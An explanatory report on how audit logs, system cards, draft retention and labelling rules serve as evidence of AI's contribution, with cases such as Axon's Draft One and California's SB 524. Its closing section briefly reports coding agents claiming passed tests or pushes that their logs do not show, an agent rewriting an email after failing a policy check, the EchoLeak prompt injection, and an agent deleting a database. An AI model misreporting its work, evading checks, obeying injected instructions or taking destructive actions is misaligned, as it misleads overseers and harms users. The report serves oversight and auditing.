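# Audit logs and system cards as evidence that AI contributed to an output

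## How evidence of AI's contribution is made and lost

A text, image, piece of code or decision rarely shows by itself whether an AI system helped to make it. A teacher may ask this about an essay, or a court about a filing, and the AI's involvement can be anything from one corrected sentence to the whole work. Audit logs and system cards are two of the records people use to find out. An audit log is a time-stamped record of events in a computer system, which an organisation keeps so that others can check later what happened. A system card is a document in which the developer of an AI model describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards at release.

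### Why the finished text is weak evidence

There is a mathematical limit to what anyone can infer from the words alone, and Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets it out for a simplified case. Suppose that every text comes either from a human source or from an AI source, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that a detector has perfect knowledge of how probable each text is under each source. The best the detector can do is to pick the source under which the text is more probable. It will still make mistakes wherever the same text could have come from either, and its smallest possible average error is

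½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are. It runs from 0, when both produce the same texts with the same probabilities, to 1, when no text that one source can produce could ever come from the other. At a TV of 0.8, to take an arbitrary figure, the ideal detector gets one text in ten wrong. Better software cannot remove that error, because the missing information is not in the text. The formula does not mean that detection always fails, and a longer text may give the detector more to work with.

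The accuracy of AI detectors depends heavily on the kind of writing they check. Schnell compares two results. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61.3% as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors. Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays and reported near-perfect separation of human and AI writing, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers. Both findings can be true because a detector can work very well on the kind of writing its makers tuned it for and badly on other kinds. A person with a single disputed document may not know which case applies.

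Schnell's calculation also assumes that each text is purely human or purely machine-made, but many disputes concern mixtures. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanly*, list four writing histories that a detector cannot reliably identify from the final text: a human draft that AI polished, a human draft that AI translated, human prose that happens to resemble AI prose, and an AI draft that a human polished. An instructor might well allow students to polish their own drafts with AI but forbid them to polish a draft that AI wrote. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detection in Russian, reviews earlier work in which an expert's edits made machine text harder to detect, and concludes that human editing harms detection more than a change of model does. Some newer tools try to estimate AI editing word by word. *MixDetect* (2026), which presents one such tool, warns that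 the tool's estimates do not establish authorship with certainty and should not be the sole basis for a decision about a person.

Even honest writers are not very reliable sources on what AI contributed to their work. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up short solutions to everyday problems and write one sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants had to say where each idea and each sentence had come from. When the chatbot supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than for work done entirely alone. When the person had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence, those odds were 86% lower. People also overrated their own accuracy. The study covered only keywords and single sentences, so the figures may not carry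 over to longer work, but they are a reason to be cautious about any declaration of AI use that a writer makes from memory.

The remaining evidence comes from the time of writing, and it exists only if someone kept it. Schnell's candidates include draft histories, notes, authenticated workspaces and supervised writing, all imperfect and some open to manipulation.

### Who can keep a record, and of what

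Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines two of the usual terms, provider and deployer. A provider is an organisation or person that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The user, a term that Article 3 doesn't define, is the individual who types the request. When an employee asks an office assistant for a draft, the employee is the user, the employer is the deployer and the company that sells the assistant is the provider. A company that builds a tool, sells it and also uses it in-house is both provider and deployer. When somebody writes a wedding speech at home with a chatbot, there is no deployer, and that person or the provider holds any record of the exchange.

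Each of these parties has access to different evidence. An employer may have thorough logs of the assistant it pays for but none of the private chatbot account an employee opens in another browser tab. Microsoft's standard auditing service, for example, includes audit logs of its own Copilot assistants, but an organisation has to turn on separate, metered billing to get logs of other companies' AI applications.

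Records also differ in what they are about. Some concern one output:

- the log entry for the exchange, and the saved prompt and reply;
- the initial draft, meaning the text as the AI produced it before any person changed it;
- a provenance mark, which is a signal attached to the output or hidden in it that shows its origin;
- a fingerprint, a short code that the provider computes from an output and stores so as to recognise a copy later.

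Other records concern a system, including system cards and transparency reports, in which a provider publishes an account of how its systems behave, how people use them or how it governs them. A system card can show that a model was able to write a competent engineering report in March, but it is not evidence that the model wrote a particular report. A saved chat may show exactly which paragraphs the model supplied without showing how often that model invented figures. To match the chat to the right system card, an investigator needs to know which version of the model was running. Microsoft's Copilot logs have fields for the model's name and version, which can provide this information.

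The idea of keeping both kinds of record predates the current rules. *AI System Documentation* (2024), part of an accountability report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, discussed documenting the design, testing and versions of AI systems. It also took up a suggestion from the publishers' group STM that researchers record what they put into an AI system and what came out, so that the material could enter a "chain of evidence".

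### Disclosure, marking and record-keeping

Disclosure means telling people that AI was used, for example in a line under an article or a notice in a chat window. Marking means attaching a machine-readable signal to the output. Record-keeping means storing proof of what happened. An organisation can do any one of these without the others, though discussions of AI transparency often treat them as the same thing. For example, a firm with Copilot auditing switched on keeps records of its staff's AI use but may disclose nothing to its clients. An image generator can embed a mark in a picture even if nobody saved the prompt.

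Schnell's own paper is a good example of disclosure, and few authors give as much detail. It describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and generated parts of early drafts, and how Schnell then rewrote most sections and corrected errors in the mathematics. A sceptical reader would still have to trust this account or ask for the chats.

Lawmakers have also distinguished between visible labels, metadata and logs. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 2025, require visible labels in specified cases and hidden labels in a file's metadata, the descriptive data in its header. Article 9 lets a service omit the visible label at a user's request if its service agreement makes clear the user's own duty to label. The service must then store the relevant logs for at least six months. These logs partly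 replace the visible label, because they can be checked during that period even though the public may see no notice.

The European Commission's *Article 50* page lists separate duties to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content so that others can detect it. The EU AI Act also requires a clear label on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, with effect from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). A provider could meet its share of these duties without keeping any conversations, since duties to keep logs come from other provisions.

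### Five stages in the life of one document

In an invented but ordinary case, an employee of an engineering firm prepares a report on flood defences for a town council. A chatbot writes the first draft, the employee reworks it over two weeks, and an image generator makes a picture of the high street under water. The council publishes the report and posts the picture on social media. Eight months later, a resident disputes the figures and asks whether AI wrote them.

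| Stage | Record that can exist | Who holds it | How it commonly goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the model | System card, test results, version history | Provider; the card is also public | A new version replaces the old one and nobody noted which was in use |
| Generation | Prompt and reply, audit log entry | Provider; deployer, if the user worked through its systems | The user closes a temporary chat or deletes a saved one; the log expires |
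| Human editing | Initial draft, version history, record of pasted text | User; deployer; maker of the writing tool | The user copies the text into a new file or saves over the draft |
| Publication or use | Provenance mark, notice to readers, published copy | Publisher, platform, anyone with the original file | Copied text leaves the file's metadata behind; a platform strips it from images |
| Dispute | Whatever has survived | Any of the above | The request to preserve evidence comes after the deletion |

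The system card is probably the record most likely to survive, since the provider published it before the employee used the model and anyone may have saved a copy. But providers update their models, and if nobody noted which version the employee used, the firm may be unable to tell which card applies.

The most direct evidence is created when the AI generates the output, and how long it lasts depends on settings that few people think about while they are working. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays in the account until the user deletes it or an employer's retention policy removes it. A deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for legal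 or security reasons. A user who leaves a temporary chat without saving it cannot reopen it from the history, although OpenAI may hold a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Deleting a chat does not delete a file that the user saved separately, so the employee might still have the chatbot's draft but no record of the prompt that produced it.

Had the employee used Copilot instead, the firm would hold its own evidence in two places. The audit log records who used the assistant, when, in which application and which files it drew on, but Microsoft notes in its training material that auditing does not capture the prompts or responses. For Copilot Chat and most other Copilot tools, those are stored in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, according to Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*. Existing retention policies do not cover that folder, so the firm's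 policy for it has to name it expressly. By default, Microsoft keeps the audit log for 180 days. After eight months, a firm on default settings would have lost the entry showing that the employee used Copilot, while the text of the exchange might still be in the mailbox.

During editing, the evidence comes from the software the writer uses. A word processor's version history can show a page of finished prose arriving in one paste, which suggests AI use, though the writer could have pasted it from their own notes. Specialised tools record more. Grammarly Authorship, one of several that *Who Asked for This?* (2026) surveys, distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text within the applications it supports. Humanly, the platform that Zhu and colleagues built, logs the writing session and any use of its built-in AI assistant. It then issues a certificate with a digital signature over selected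 fields, so that a reader can detect later changes to them. Such tools are much better placed than a detector to show AI's contribution, but they cover only what happens inside them. If the employee reads the chatbot's answer on a phone and types it in by hand, the log will record it as typed text.

The writer also has to agree to the recording. Zhu and colleagues ran a user study with 30 people in each role. Those who checked certificates rated the experience 4.36 out of 5, and those who wrote under observation rated it 3.73. Some of the writers were uneasy about such detailed recording. The flood report, like most office documents, would probably have no such certificate. If the employee edited the chatbot's draft in a single file and saved over it, that draft may be gone too.

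Content often loses its metadata when it is published. When someone copies a paragraph into an email or a web page, the metadata of the original file stays behind. Pictures and videos can carry a mark of their origin, but platforms often remove it. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials (signed metadata that shows a file's origin) and posted it on eight platforms. All eight stripped the metadata. Only YouTube gave viewers any disclosure, in a description that they had to click to see.

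The labels that viewers see have since improved, but unevenly. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported posting more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Mismatched formats are part of the reason. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Instagram seems to read one kind of origin metadata and LinkedIn another, so the council's picture could be labelled on one site but not the other. A missing label is therefore very weak evidence that a picture is human-made.

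By the time the resident complains, the firm can search only the records that still exist. A litigation hold, which is a duty to keep material that may be evidence in a legal case, prevents only deletions after it takes effect. OpenAI exempts data it must keep for legal reasons from its 30-day deletion, but a hold in the eighth month will not recover a chat that the employee deleted in the second. The firm can also create new evidence by asking the employee to explain the figures and rework them under a changed assumption. Schnell recommends this kind of oral questioning for students. It tests whether a person understands the work, which may be what the council cares about most, but it does not show how the report was produced.

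Suppose, though, that the employee had kept everything, and the files showed that the chatbot drafted six of the nine sections, the employee rewrote four of those six, and every figure came from the firm's own spreadsheet. The resident asked whether AI wrote the figures, and the files are enough to answer that. But two people with the complete record could still disagree about whether AI wrote the report until they agree on what "wrote" covers.

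## What counts as AI involvement

Whether the chatbot "wrote" the flood report depends on why someone is asking. The resident wants to know where the numbers came from, while a teacher with a disputed essay may care more about who worked out the argument. It is usually easier to establish what the AI did than whether it was the author, and different kinds of help leave different traces.

### Degrees of involvement

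| What the AI did | Record that would show it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Research: found or summarised material for a person who then wrote the text | Saved prompts and replies, or a log of the files and pages the assistant drew on | The finished text may contain no trace of it |
| Outline: proposed the structure or the arguments | The saved outline, next to the finished text | Two people writing on one topic may choose a similar structure anyway |
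| Correction: fixed spelling, grammar or phrasing | The text before and after the AI's changes | Writers rarely keep the earlier version |
| Translation: put a person's text into another language | The original text, with an earlier date, and the AI's translation | The original may itself come from an AI |
| First draft: wrote a version that a person then changed | The initial draft and the final text | Writers often save over the initial draft |
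| Full text: wrote what the person published or sent | A saved reply that matches the published text word for word | The match does not show whether anyone read the text first |
| Autonomous action: sent, filed or bought something without a person approving each step | A log of the system's actions, with its instructions and any approvals | Without the instructions, nobody can tell what the person intended |

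The table is ordered roughly from the smallest AI share of the output to the largest, but that order is a poor guide to importance. If an AI found the only rainfall data that the flood report relies on, its research affected the conclusions more than any amount of correction would have. One document can also involve several kinds of help, and proof of one does not rule out the others. A saved chat in which someone pastes in a paragraph and asks for better grammar is good evidence of correction, but another chatbot could have written the paragraph.

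A log may be the only record of what an AI agent did. An AI agent is a system that carries out steps by itself, such as filling in a web form or sending an email. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the EU's duty to mark AI output to text that an agent produces for people to read, but not to web requests or actions in a browser. If an agent cancels a hotel booking on a website, there may be no marked text to examine, and anyone checking whether the agent or its user cancelled it will need a log.

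### Retyped outlines and rewritten drafts

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an outline, reads it on a phone and types an essay that follows it point by point. The student wrote every sentence, and software that records the writing session will show hours of ordinary typing, but the outline determined what the essay argues and in what order. Only the saved chat could reveal this, and a reader would have to judge whether the essay and the outline are more alike than their shared topic would explain.

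When a person rewrites every sentence of an AI draft, software that compares the two versions may find almost no shared wording, and the writer can truthfully say that the words are their own. But the AI may still have chosen the facts and introduced the mistakes. If the AI draft cited a river gauge that does not exist and the final report cites the same gauge, part of the AI's contribution survived the rewriting. The comparison also depends on knowing which version came first, because a human draft that an AI rewrote would show just as little overlap.

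No percentage of changed words can settle either case for every purpose. A school might reasonably allow the outline if it wants to test prose, but not if it wants to test argument.

### How the EU drew the line

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI output and deployers to label deepfakes and some published text. Neither duty depends on AI having produced a minimum share of the content, and the European Commission confirms that content mixing human and AI material can still need a mark.

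The experts who drafted a code of practice for these duties first tried to grade the AI's contribution. Under the first draft, from December 2025, deployers would sort deepfakes and published text into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content. A human-written article that an AI had summarised or rewritten would have counted as AI-assisted. The final code of June 2026 dropped this common taxonomy, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), and focuses on how labels should look and where they should go. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

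The code's optional icons preserve some of the distinction. Philip Lee, another law firm, describes when a publisher should use each one. The "fully AI-generated" icon is for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from the prompt. The "partially AI-modified" icon is for human-made content later changed with AI. A basic icon shows only that AI was involved, and a publisher can add words to explain how. An AI draft that a person reworked fits neither of the two specific descriptions, because it contains human writing but did not begin as human work. The basic icon seems the best fit, but a reader who sees it without an explanation will not learn how much the AI wrote.

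The Act does exempt some minor help from marking. A provider need not mark output to the extent that its system performs an assistive function for standard editing, or does not substantially alter what the user put in. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Its guidelines of July 2026 give examples on both sides of the line:

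- **No mark needed:** spellchecking, grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, translation, transcripts of conversations, removing red-eye from a photograph, blurring faces.
- **Mark needed:** summaries, rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning, adding or removing people in a picture so that its meaning changes.

Rewriting is the least clear of these. The general definition treats a material change to meaning, style *or* intent as going beyond standard editing, while the example of rewriting describes changes to style, structure *and* meaning. An AI that turns a stiff legal letter into friendly prose without altering its content would meet the general definition but not fully match the example. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, and they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

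In a consultation draft of May 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed AI translations, blurred faces and black-and-white pictures converted to colour among the changes that need a mark. By July it had moved all of these to the exempt list, although the Act's wording on standard editing had not changed. As a result, an AI may have chosen every word of a translation under investigation, and the provider may have had no duty to mark it.

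A separate exception lets a deployer publish text about matters of public interest without a label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review has to include fact-checking, so correcting the spelling or rewriting every sentence for style is not enough. An editor who checks every fact in an AI article can publish it without a label even if they change nothing. The exception no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The flood report could appear without a label if a qualified engineer had checked it properly, even though a chatbot drafted most of its sections.

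None of this requires anyone to record how a text was produced. The guidelines say that providers need not keep a full history of where content came from and how it was changed.

### How Draft One writes a police report

That history can matter a great deal in a criminal case. Prosecutors use police reports to decide on charges, and judges use them to decide whether to release a suspect before trial. Axon, the American maker of Tasers and body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that writes the first draft of a report's narrative.

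Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer writes a report with Draft One. When the officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads to Axon's evidence system and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can open Draft One, choose one or more recordings, and enter the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer also chooses a length, from about 200 words to 600–800. Draft One suggests details that might improve the draft, and the officer can respond in typed or spoken notes. The system then turns the transcript and notes into a narrative, with marked gaps where the audio lacked necessary information. The officer edits the text, deals with the gaps and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail.

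Departments can switch on further safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft, including one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another requires the officer to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. Axon counts moved words as changes, so an officer could pass this test without correcting any facts. By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest, but a department can lift both restrictions.

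### Vanishing drafts and thin logs

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One. Using Axon's manuals and public records from dozens of police agencies, EFF found that Draft One saved neither the draft it generated nor any edited version. The officer pasted the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. If the report contained a false statement, no stored draft could show whether the AI or the officer had introduced it.

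The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but EFF found no way for a department to export a list of all the reports that began in Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not produce such a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025, because it required each one to mention Draft One and could search for the name. Axon did track which reports used the tool, and it exported the data for the police in Frederick, Colorado, when they struggled to answer a journalist's request.

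EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, and its claim that Axon built the product to avoid audits is partly about motive. But Axon's explanation gives the claim some support. At a roundtable, an Axon product manager said the company did not store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. The manager also presented this as an advantage for departments, which would not have to worry about extra copies.

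Another Axon employee compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report they type. EFF answers that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of the software and the officer. EFF has the better argument on AI involvement, because a discarded AI draft may be the only direct evidence of what the AI contributed, whereas an officer's discarded drafts show how the officer's own wording changed.

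Police users have defended the reports on other grounds. *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Jason Lucas, an Oklahoma City detective, who said that everything in such a report "was heard" and that the AI creates no evidence. The committee disagreed, because these systems draw inferences as well as transcribing. It pointed to testimony about a medical AI tool that described a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. Lucas's defence also fits the current product less well, because officers can now add their own notes and, if their department allows it, generate a draft without a recording.

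Supporters also say that the tools give officers more time for other work. According to the committee, the only randomised trial of this claim found no measurable difference in the time officers spent on reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept narratives written with AI help.

### What Axon keeps now

Axon's 2026 manual describes a feature, planned for release in December 2025, that lets American departments keep the original draft. Axon says the feature supports new laws that require this. It saves the draft as it was before the officer inserted it into the report and started editing. The setting is off by default, and even when a department turns it on, Axon does not save the edited versions. Axon never stores the officer's typed and spoken notes, but the log shows whether the officer supplied any.

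The logs now contain more than the ones EFF described. They include the incident type and charge level the officer entered, so a supervisor can see whether an officer who was blocked from drafting a felony report changed the entry and tried again. A department can run a single report on Draft One use by all its officers, which addresses one of EFF's main complaints. The new feature also logs each download or deletion of an original draft and each change to the retention settings.

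Some gaps remain. Many departments paste the narrative into another company's records system, which leaves the signed report outside Axon's software. An officer can also copy up to half the draft, in passages of up to 250 characters, before the system requires a signature. The log would still show the request for the draft.

### California's rule on first drafts

SB 524, now section 13663 of California's Penal Code, requires police departments to keep some of this evidence. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill. The association's director, Kate Chatfield, said in *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín, that everyone in the legal system deserves to know who wrote the police report.

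AGORA's *California SB 524*, a copy of the enacted text in an archive of AI laws, requires every department to have a policy for reports that AI generated in full or in part. Such a report must name each AI program and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign it to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify at least the person who used the AI and any footage that went into the report.

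The enacted text requires departments to keep the "first draft", which it defines as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". A department may discard every version between that draft and the signed report. Summaries of the law differ on whether departments must keep all drafts or only the first. A machine-generated summary on AGORA's page refers to keeping "drafts generated by AI" in one place and the first draft in another.

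The definition was a late addition. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 did not define a first draft, and it required the AI program, rather than the department, to maintain an audit trail. The final wording still leaves some doubt about whether Draft One "solely" produces the text when it works an officer's notes into the narrative. The natural reading is probably that it does, since the AI chooses the wording. It is also unclear which version counts as the first if an officer discards one draft and generates another.

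The law's definition of AI is narrow as well. It covers systems that write narratives from camera audio or video, and systems that turn an officer's dictated report into an AI-enhanced narrative. A general chatbot that wrote a report from an officer's typed notes would arguably fall outside it, even if the report read exactly like a Draft One narrative.

When the governor signed the bill, EFF described three possibilities for departments that used Draft One: Axon could change the product, officers could save the drafts themselves, or departments could stop using it. Axon has since changed the product, so a department can comply in 2026 without officers saving drafts by hand. The feature's existence does not show that a particular department uses it, and a department that keeps Axon's default setting will not have the first drafts in Axon's system.

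A second setting deletes drafts in Axon's evidence system when the related footage reaches the end of its retention period. If a department keeps its reports for longer than its footage, this setting will delete the draft before the law allows, and Axon advises such departments not to use it. To check whether a department complied, a defence lawyer could ask for the log of its settings, which should show when an administrator turned draft retention on.

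### Comparing a first draft with a signed report

In an invented traffic stop, an officer uses Draft One, and the department keeps the first draft as SB 524 requires. Part of the narrative changes as follows:

| First draft | Signed report | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| The driver stated that he had consumed two beers. | The driver told me he had drunk two beers. | The officer reworded the AI's sentence |
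| A gap for signs of impairment | His eyes were red and his speech was slow. | The officer supplied this sentence |
| He agreed to a search of the vehicle. | He agreed to a search of the vehicle. | The AI's sentence is unchanged |

With both texts, a defence lawyer can tell which words were in the AI's draft and which the officer added later. The sentence about the search is likely to matter most. Suppose the driver says "yeah" several times on the recording while the officer is talking. EFF has pointed out that people often say "yeah" to show they are listening, and that an AI might take it for agreement. The two documents would be identical whether the officer replayed the recording, decided the driver did consent and left the sentence alone, or signed without thinking about it.

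The officer's other edits are weak evidence that the report is accurate. The officer reworded the sentence about the beers, which suggests that they read it, but not that they compared it with the recording. The sentence about the driver's eyes must have come from the officer, since audio alone could not supply it, but it may still be wrong.

Even the origin of the search sentence is less certain than the table suggests. If the officer typed "driver fine with search" into the notes before generating the draft, the AI would have put the officer's own claim into formal prose. The log would show that the officer had supplied notes, but not what was in them.

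By signing the report, the officer vouches that they checked it, and a lawyer can question them about that. The recording is better evidence of whether the driver consented. Axon's logs record when an officer opens a piece of evidence, so an entry for the recording between the draft and the signature would show that the officer opened it before signing, but not whether they listened to the part about the search.

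## What usage monitoring and audit logs record, and when a log can be trusted

Axon's log can help a defence lawyer because it links each event to a particular police report. Many organisations monitor their staff's AI use without keeping such specific records. Usage monitoring means watching how people use an AI system, whether or not anyone keeps a lasting record. An employer can learn a lot from it about AI use in general but still have no information about a particular disputed document.

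### Why a dashboard is not a log

Suppose the engineering firm behind the flood report has a dashboard showing that 140 employees sent 9,000 requests to the firm's AI assistant in March. The firm could use those numbers to decide how many licences to buy, but not to find out whether any of the requests produced the flood figures. A count of one employee's visits is only slightly more helpful, since someone who opened the assistant 30 times in a week might have been translating emails. A manager could also read a random sample of conversations. Each sampled conversation links a request to its output, but a manager who reads one in a hundred has a 99% chance of missing any particular conversation.

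An organisation that says it "monitors AI use" could mean that it logs events, monitors those logs in real time or analyses old logs on dashboards. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for hiring software with separate questions about each. A log may hold only metadata, such as times and user names, or the full inputs and outputs. In the Australian government's AI technical standard, *Statement 4* lists switching the capture of inputs and outputs on or off as one part of setting up an audit log, so two agencies could follow the same standard and hold very different evidence.

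An organisation's own logs also miss the use of AI tools it has not approved, such as an employee's private chatbot account. Its network records might show that a work laptop connected to the chatbot's website at 10:14, but usually not what the employee typed, and they would show nothing if the employee used a phone on mobile data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that even with approved tools, deployers may be unable to monitor some of the material users give a model. An empty log is therefore weak evidence that an employee worked without AI.

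### What a useful entry contains

In the invented entry below, the firm's assistant drafts one section of the flood report and the firm logs everything.

| Field | Question it helps to answer | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Did this happen before the disputed text existed? | 3 March 2026, 10:14:07 UTC |
| User | Whose account made the request? | Employee 0417 |
| Model version | Which system card applies? | Drafting model 4.1, February build |
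| Instructions in force | What had the firm already told the model to do? | Report template, version 7 |
| Input | What did the user ask for? | "Draft section 3 from the attached gauge readings" |
| Retrieved sources | Where could the facts have come from? | gauges.xlsx, as saved on 2 March |
| Output | Which words did the AI supply? | 412 words, stored in full as draft 3-a |
| Tool actions | What did the AI do besides write? | Read gauges.xlsx; created section-3.docx |
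| Human edits | What did a person change? | Employee 0417 changed 96 words, 3 March, 11:02; both versions stored |
| Approval | Who accepted the result? | Engineer 0088 approved version 3-c, 5 March |

Because the edits and the approval came after the AI's reply, a log that doesn't allow old entries to be rewritten has to record them as separate entries, linked by a shared request number. The user field identifies only an account, so a colleague using that person's unlocked computer would leave the same entry.

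*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches such fields to the causes they can reveal. The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions, can reveal a fault in the system's setup. User prompts and retrieved material can reveal a problem in the circumstances of a particular request. The model's output can help identify both kinds of problem, as well as the model's own mistakes. If section 3 gives the wrong river level, the stored spreadsheet would show whether the wrong number was already there, and the output would show whether the model miscopied a correct one. A log with only the time and the user would not be enough to tell which happened.

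Real logs often lack basic fields. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of more than 28 million actions by coding agents on GitHub, has no model recorded for 25.3% of its sessions. A researcher may be able to tell which files the agent changed in those sessions, but not which model it used.

### What AI agents add

A chatbot may draft a section of a report in a single request and reply. An agent with the same job might read a folder of files, ask a second agent to check the figures and email the result. Investigators then need to know the order of the steps as well as their content. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with reporting security incidents, recommends describing the agent's whole path to the incident. It also recommends collecting message histories, execution logs and the origin of any outside data, some of which may exist only while the agent is running.

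A log that lists every step can still be of little use if its entries lack detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the log at all, from fidelity, whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. If a log shows that an agent queried a customer database but omits the query and the result, nobody can tell from it whose details the agent saw. The paper also describes an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log recorded only the final email, an auditor could not tell whether it was a routine message or an attempt to get around the policy.

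Delegation can also obscure who started an action. If one agent passes a task to another, and the second agent fetches sensitive data, a log of the data request may not mention the first agent. *Agent Flight Recorder*, a prototype logging system by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), has a field for the requesting agent's identity, the limits of the authority it passed on, and a pointer to the matching entry in that agent's log. The prototype also records the action the model proposed separately from the command the software ran, because the two can differ.

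Such structure makes a log much easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one safety check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant match. The researchers designed both the incident and the queries, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

Some of an agent's actions take effect in systems its operator does not control. Ezell and colleagues point out that a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the agent or the user accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. Under *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers build the logging, deployers configure it, and whoever coordinates a group of agents keeps their records consistent across organisations. An investigator may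 therefore need records from several companies to follow one task.

An agent's summary of its work is not a substitute for the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with their session logs. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained no test run, only searches through the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no command that would have done so.

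Researchers disagree about whether to log a model's reasoning, the intermediate text that many models produce before they act. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it because it may reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may be private, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Leaving it out probably matters little for establishing AI involvement, because the output and the actions show what the AI contributed. Even Ezell and colleagues accept that the reasoning text does not always match how the model reached its answer.

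### What investigators can reconstruct

In 2025 security researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, and the model's reasoning and outputs.

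*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) scores how much of an incident someone can reconstruct. Its three public cases, including one in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database, each scored 57.1%, compared with a mean of 71.1% for similar simulated incidents. The public evidence showed clearly who acted and what the agent did, but it did not establish which policy applied or what the agent had permission to do. The identical scores suggest that the scale is coarse, and the companies may hold unpublished logs. Still, it is plausible that evidence of permissions and policies would be missing, because these are often recorded in emails and settings pages that people may not think of as part of the log.

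### Approvals as log entries

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes a design that records those decisions in the log. It starts with an imagined bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was running, with which settings, and who approved it. In many organisations, this information is scattered across several tools and email threads.

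Their design uses small pieces of software called emitters, which send an event to the log whenever something important happens to the system. During development, these events include the start of fine-tuning (further training on specialised data), evaluation results and the saving of a new model version. Later events cover deployment, changes to prompts or settings, use of the system, blocks by safety filters, and incidents. All events share core fields, such as the time, the person or software responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The bank could use those identifiers to list every event logged for its mortgage chatbot in the weeks before the complaint.

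The same log also records people's decisions. An approval event records that someone authorised a model or a wider release. A risk waiver records an exception to the normal controls, and an attestation records a statement, for example that the bank has a licence for its training data. Each entry includes the responsible person, the reasons and any conditions. If the bank had approved the chatbot for a small trial and somebody then opened it to all customers, the order of the events would show this.

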